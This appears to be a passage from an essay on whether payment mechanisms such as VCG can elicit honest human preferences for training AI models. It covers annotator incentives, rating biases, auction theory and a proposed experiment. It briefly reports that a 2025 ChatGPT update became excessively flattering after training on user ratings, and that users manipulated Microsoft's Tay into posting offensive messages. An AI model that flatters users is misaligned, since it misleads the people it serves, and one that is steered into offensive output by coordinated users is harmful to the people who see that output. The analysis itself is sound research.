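Suppose annotators are paid when they choose the same response, and reading two responses carefully takes effort worth 30 cents to an annotator. Two careful annotators agree 80% of the time, while one who guesses agrees with a careful one 50% of the time. Careful reading therefore raises the chance of a match by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a match pays more than \$1.

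If people have no preference between the responses, even careful annotators match only half the time, so they earn nothing extra by reading, however much a match pays.

Payment might still help someone form a preference by giving her a reason to think. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some unsettled views on moral questions may become firmer with deliberation. But a preference formed this way may depend on how the developer framed the question.

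### Do the errors average out?

Defenders of current practice can reply that individual answers don't need to be reliable if there are enough of them. This is true of independent errors. Suppose each rater's score differs from the right one by a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, plus a bias $b$ that all raters share. With $n$ raters, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is

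$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} .$$

The table uses a random error of 25 points and a shared bias of 5.

| Raters | Error from independent noise alone | Error with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error. For two wordings of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor prompts, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Individual answers were about equally unstable in both pairs, but the differences cancelled out only in the software pair. The reactor result could also reflect a real difference between the requests, since a single researcher judged them equivalent.

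RLHF usually starts from comparisons rather than scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of people choose response A over response B, the difference in reward is

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose people have no real preference between two responses, but 60% pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The model then estimates an advantage of 0.41 for the longer response. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.20 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, so more data make the developer more certain of a preference that nobody has. Randomizing the order of the responses would cancel a bias towards whichever comes first, but it wouldn't remove the bias towards length, because order doesn't change which response is longer.

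Independent errors don't disappear completely in this model either. If 80% of people choose A, its advantage is 1.39. If half of all the people answer at random instead, only 65% choose A, and its advantage falls to 0.62 however many people take part. A still wins, but the preference for it looks much weaker, so A may lose out when training trades it off against something else.

Whether the estimate of 0.62 is wrong depends on why some people answered at random. If they have no preference, their difference in reward is zero, and the average over everyone is 0.69, which is close to the estimate. If they would have chosen like the others after reading the responses, the right answer is 1.39. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell indifference from carelessness.

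### Asking the same question twice

Repeating some questions is a cheap way to gather evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add \$250 to a \$5,000 budget.

Repeating a question can't reveal that people understand it differently if each person answers consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, although a clearer question might remove it.

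Whether a developer can justify discarding inconsistent annotators also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may apply the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A developer can reasonably discard inconsistent annotators in the first two roles, but if they represent the public, discarding them changes who is represented. In PluriHarms, it would leave a stricter group.

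Filtering for consistency can also favour people who misreport on purpose. A lobby group whose members rate every cautious response zero will pass every repeat test, while an honest person with mixed feelings may fail. A developer who gives consistent annotators more weight would increase the group's influence.

Letting people abstain is safer. Under VCG, a group with no preference can report the same value for every option, which leaves the decision to the others and costs the group nothing. The developer should offer this choice explicitly, because survey researchers have found that the pattern of answers changes sharply when people can say "I don't know".

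## How much is lost in practice

A mechanism that no longer guarantees honest reports can still lead to a good decision. In the first example, B won by 70 to 60, so groups 2 and 3 could have reported any values for B that added up to more than 60 without changing the result. A developer cares about how often false reports lead to a worse model.

### Mistakes that change nothing

The best field evidence that mistakes can be harmless comes from university admissions. *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) studied applicants in the Australian state of Victoria, who could rank up to 12 courses. Many courses had a full-fee version, at about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, and an otherwise identical reduced-fee version, typically at about 7,000. An applicant who lists only the full-fee version despite having room for both has clearly made a mistake. Of the 2,915 applicants who listed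 a full-fee course that also had a reduced-fee version, 1,009 made this mistake.

The researchers then added the missing course back to one applicant's list at a time, leaving everyone else's list unchanged. This changed the result for between 14 and 201 of the 1,009, depending on where on the list they put the course. Applicants with lower scores made the mistake more often, which suggests that many left out courses they had little chance of getting. The count covers only this recognisable mistake, so it doesn't rule out others that did more harm.

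Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, prove a general version for deferred acceptance. In a large market, the result stays close to the one that honest lists would produce, even if almost all applicants misreport. The 2017 model assumes that colleges rank applicants strictly by scores that applicants know before they apply, and that nearly all the mistakes do the applicant almost no harm. The proof fails where schools break ties by a later lottery, as in New York, because no school is then out of reach. *Mistaken Play in the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (2017) finds that mistakes can significantly help or hinder the sorting of the best students into the best schools.

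A single model shared by everyone is different because all the mistakes affect one decision. Suppose 510,000 users prefer A and 490,000 prefer B, but 5% of A's supporters misread the question and vote for B. B then wins by 515,500 to 484,500. Correcting any one of the 25,500 mistaken votes wouldn't change the result, so a test that corrects one person at a time would classify them all as harmless. As with averaged ratings, the danger comes from mistakes that mostly favor the same side.

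### When nobody's report matters much

Having many participants can also remove the incentive to lie. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if the most anyone can expect to gain by lying shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. This must hold whatever distribution the others' reports follow, as long as the reports are independent and every type of report is possible.

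Government bond auctions show the difference this makes. If every winner pays the same market-clearing price, a bidder might lower that price by asking for fewer bonds, but this rarely works when there are many bidders. If winners pay their own bids, each gains by bidding just above the expected clearing price, however many rivals there are. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found considerable underbidding when winners paid their own bids and almost none when they all paid the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders. They also describe how the Wharton School, in the manual for its course allocation system, told students to report their true preferences because one student among 1,600 couldn't influence the prices.

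Their main proof uses envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another participant's result to their own. A lie gets the liar the treatment that another type of person receives, and it slightly changes the overall distribution of reports. The liar gains nothing from the first effect because of envy-freeness, and the second effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of participants $n$ grows.

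When everyone gets the same model and pays the same amount, nobody can envy anyone, so every rule that treats people alike is strategy-proof in the large, even one that picks the least popular assistant. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that this criterion therefore isn't useful for voting and public goods. They propose a stricter version, under which honesty must sometimes be clearly better than some lie, and rules for shared decisions fail it.

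As more people take part, the reward for honesty shrinks along with the temptation to lie. In the earlier example, where two people chose a level of caution under VCG fees, a person whose report missed the truth by $\delta$ lost $\delta^2/2$. With $n$ people, the same mechanism picks the average of the reported ideals, and the person loses $\delta^2/n$. Someone whose report misses by 2 therefore loses 2 points in a group of two and 0.004 points in a group of a thousand.

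Majority voting has the same problem. Suppose a user prefers A to B by \$10. The table lists her average gain from voting for A instead of B, which is \$10 times the chance that the other votes are tied.

| Other voters | Each is equally likely to prefer A or B | Each prefers A with a probability of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 cents | 78 cents |
| 10,000 | 8 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 cents | Practically zero |

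If a million voters each value their preferred option \$10 more than the other, and 51% prefer A, choosing A is worth \$200,000 more to them in total than choosing B. Yet none of them has a financial reason to spend a minute reading the options.

People with a much larger stake, or who enjoy campaigning, will vote anyway. Suppose 60% of a million users prefer A, but only 0.5% of A's supporters vote, compared with 1% of B's. B wins by 4,000 votes to 3,000, although every vote is honest.

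*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) shows that even a tiny cost of taking part can substantially reduce the seller's revenue in a small auction. One bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the other's anywhere from 5 to 10. The first bidder can't win when her value is below 5, so the slightest cost of bidding keeps her out. The losing bid sets the price in a second-price auction, so her absence in those cases lowers the seller's average revenue from 4.58 to 3.33. Under VCG, groups that expect to lose would also stay away, and the developer would never learn how much the decision harmed them.

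Asking fewer people encourages careful voting. In the evenly split case, a voter who faces 100 others has a hundred times as much reason to vote carefully as one who faces a million. A developer can also afford to pay a small group of voters for their time.

### Good decisions without honest reports

Some mechanisms guarantee a reasonable result even when people report strategically. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) describes a seller who offers several items in separate first-price auctions to bidders who value each extra item less the more items they already have. Every equilibrium of these auctions achieves at least 63% of the best possible total value.

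Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, derive such bounds from a property they call smoothness. Take any set of bids, and let $R$ be the total that people pay under them. A mechanism is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if each person $i$ has some alternative bid, which would give them a payoff of $u_i'$ if the others kept their bids, such that

$$\sum_i u_i' \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT} - \mu R,$$

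where OPT is the best possible total value. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching to the alternative, so people's actual payoffs add up to at least the right-hand side. Total value equals these payoffs plus the payments $R$. If $\mu$ is 1, the payments cancel out, and total value is at least $\lambda$ times the best possible. For a first-price auction, $\lambda$ is $1-1/e$, or about 0.63.

Syrgkanis and Tardos extend the result to people who don't know each other's values and to people who learn by trial and error. For simultaneous auctions, they also allow for hard budgets, provided that each person's value counts only up to their budget. For second-price auctions, the result also requires that people don't bid above their values, but bidders in laboratory experiments often do.

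These bounds are strong for private goods but very weak for a shared decision. If people bid for public projects and pay what they bid for the winning one, the guarantee with $n$ people is

$$\frac{1-e^{-n}}{n},$$

which is 32% with three groups, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred. A developer could guarantee slightly more on average by picking one person at random and following her wishes. The figure is also about as low as the $1/k$ limit on truthful RLHF without payments. Syrgkanis and Tardos left it as an important open question whether any mechanism of this kind has a guarantee that doesn't fall as more people take part.

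*Equilibrium in Combinatorial Public Projects* (Lucier, Singer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the result really is this bad. With eleven people, ten value assistant A at 10, B at 1 and C at zero, and the eleventh values only C, at 10. A is therefore worth 100 in total. Suppose each of the ten bids 1 for B and nothing for A, the eleventh bids 10 for C, and the developer breaks the tie in favour of B. One of the ten could get A only by bidding at least 10 for it, which is all that A is worth to them. Nobody gains by changing their bid alone, so the group is stuck with B, which is worth 10 in total.

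The ten would avoid this loss if they could agree to bid for A together. Lucier and colleagues prove that if no group can gain by changing its bids jointly, the best possible value exceeds the actual one by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For a single choice, the loss disappears if people bid in turn and each sees the earlier bids, but this result assumes that everyone knows everyone else's values and can reason backwards from the last bidder.

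Coordination can therefore improve a mechanism's results as well as worsen them. *Item Bidding for Combinatorial Public Projects* (Markakis and Telelis, 2014) finds that a mechanism with VCG-based payments does better the more people can coordinate, and achieves at least half of the best possible value if any group can. That guarantee can't hold if people bid far above their values. In the earlier example of collusion, two groups each reported 1,000 for B and won a decision worth 70 in total, when the alternative was worth 500. No set of groups could change that result to benefit all its members, yet it achieved only 14% of the best possible value.

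### Why organisations seldom use VCG

Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that he knew of nobody who had run a general VCG mechanism in real commerce, beyond second-price auctions and sales of identical items. He attributed this to practical problems, including collusion, false names, invented bids, limited budgets and the difficulty of computing the best outcome. In one case involving a limited budget, he advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at \$85 million but could finance only \$65 million. The seller could not tell from the bidding that the licence was worth more to the bidder.

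One of his objections is that truthful reports reveal confidential information. Suppose a builder whose true cost is \$100 million wins a public contract, and the next-lowest bid is \$150 million. The builder receives \$150 million, but if the bids are public, its banks, suppliers and unions know that it has \$50 million to spare and will bargain harder. It would do better to overstate its cost. A company that tells an AI developer how much it values a model takes a similar risk, because the developer may also sell the company access and could use the report to set next year's price.

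A series of truthful auctions also need not be truthful as a whole. A concrete firm that needs one ton of sand before Wednesday, and can buy it in an auction on Monday or Tuesday, has no dominant strategy on Monday because its best bid depends on the price it expects on Tuesday. AI developers often replace their models, so a hospital that expects a new model in three months has to guess the new model's behavior before it can say what the current decision is worth.

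VCG has become more common since Rothkopf wrote. Facebook has used it to sell advertising and Google for contextual ads, so his objections don't rule it out everywhere. But advertisers compete for separate places on a page, report a single number such as the value of a click, and take part in a huge number of small auctions. A group that wants to influence a shared model reports a whole reward model, pays one large fee and gets little feedback.

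The most impressive truthful design in use is probably the auction in which the US government bought back broadcasting rights from television stations in 2016 and 2017. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal helped design it. The government offered each station a high price and lowered it round by round, and the station only had to say whether it would still sell. A station that refused stayed on the air. When a computer calculated that a station would no longer fit into the remaining channels, the station's price stopped falling and the government bought its rights at that price. The government paid 175 stations about \$10 billion and sold the freed spectrum to mobile phone companies and others for nearly \$20 billion.

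Honesty was obviously best for an owner with one station, because refusing a price meant keeping the licence. Owners of several stations could gain by withholding one to raise the price of another. The freed spectrum was also sold in a clock auction, with rising prices, but this wasn't strategyproof for companies that wanted several licences, since they could keep prices down by asking for fewer.

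This design worked because each station had its own fallback, guaranteed whatever the other stations answered. A user who refuses a price for a more permissive assistant has no such fallback if everyone must share one model. A developer could provide a fallback by offering several versions of the assistant, or settings that each customer controls. Much of the disagreement about tone and length would then not need a collective decision.

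### How AI developers collect preferences

Developers' documents describe three main sources of preferences. The first is paid annotators. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported hiring about 40 contractors, selected partly for their agreement with its researchers. In Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, annotators picked the better of two responses and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta trained its reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the annotator had marked a larger difference, so an annotator who always marked the largest difference would have gained influence.

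Coyne notes that developers may check annotators against the developer's own answers or against each other, and that technical reports often omit the reasons for such choices. These checks give an annotator who could lose the job over unexpected answers a reason to guess what the developer wants, which is a different incentive from the one that truthful mechanisms address.

In May 2025, OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not blame users for manipulating their ratings. Users can honestly like a flattering answer, so payments that reward truthful ratings wouldn't have prevented the problem.

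Some developers have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out their intended behaviour.

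None of these exercises charged people for influence or used payments designed to make honesty their best strategy. The accounts date from 2022 to 2025 and leave out many details, so a developer may have tried such payments since then or in private.

There is little evidence that people report strategically to AI developers. The clearest case of deliberate manipulation is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day in 2016, after what the company called a coordinated attack by some users led the chatbot to post offensive messages. Those users exploited how Tay responded to messages and weren't reporting preferences. The published attacks on chatbot leaderboards were simulations.

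This could mean that strategic reporting is rare. A contractor who rates responses for a wage usually has little interest in how the model turns out, and a member of a public panel may not expect to affect it. But it could also mean that developers can't recognise strategic reporting, because an exaggerated preference looks just like a strong one. The incentive to exaggerate would grow if hospitals, companies or political groups knew that their reports would shape a model they depended on.

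### An experiment that would measure the damage

A laboratory experiment could settle much of this by giving participants known preferences over a real model. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers form groups of six and give each participant a private card that sets a money value on features of the model's answers, such as brevity, formality and the number of warnings. Software measures these features on a fixed set of test questions.
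2. Each participant scores sample responses. The researchers fine-tune a small open-weight model on the group's scores and pay each participant what that model is worth according to their card, minus any fee.
3. A third of the groups use a simple sum of scores, a third use the sum with VCG fees, and a third use the median weight for each feature.
4. Within each third, half of the groups have enough cash for any fee, and half have a hard budget below the typical fee. The same budgets apply under the rules without fees, as a comparison.
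5. Half of the groups in each of these conditions can chat before they report.

The researchers would also train a model on the scores that each group's cards imply. If $W$ is the total value of a model to the group, the share of the possible improvement that misreporting destroys is

$$L=\frac{W_{\text{honest}}-W_{\text{actual}}}{W_{\text{honest}}-W_{\text{initial}}}.$$

An $L$ of 0 means false reports did no harm, and an $L$ of 1 means the group did no better than it would have with the initial model. The researchers should choose cards for which honest training makes a large difference, since $L$ is unstable when the denominator is small. They should also calculate $L$ separately using each mechanism's own honest result and using the model with the highest total value, because the median can choose badly even when everyone is honest.

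Correcting one participant's report at a time, and then all six together, would show whether mistakes that are harmless alone do damage in combination. A computer search could also look for each participant's most profitable lie. An and Du warn that such searches can miss the best lie and make a mechanism look more truthful than it is, so the result would be a lower limit on how much each participant could gain by lying.

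With 20 groups in each of the 12 conditions, the experiment would need 1,440 people. If $L$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 between groups, comparing two mechanisms with 80 groups each would probably detect a difference of about 0.13. The theory predicts that $L$ will be close to zero under VCG with ample cash and no chat, and will rise when participants can plan together or can't afford the fees. If $L$ stayed low in all these conditions while most reports were false, that would be strong evidence for robustness.

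Experiments with groups of six can't show what happens among a million users, but researchers can imitate a large group cheaply with computer players. Each participant could report alongside either 5 or 999 computer players that always tell the truth, after being told how many there are. Working out the values on the card would take a few minutes of dull arithmetic. The share of people who skip the arithmetic in the larger group would show how quickly careful reporting disappears when each report hardly matters.
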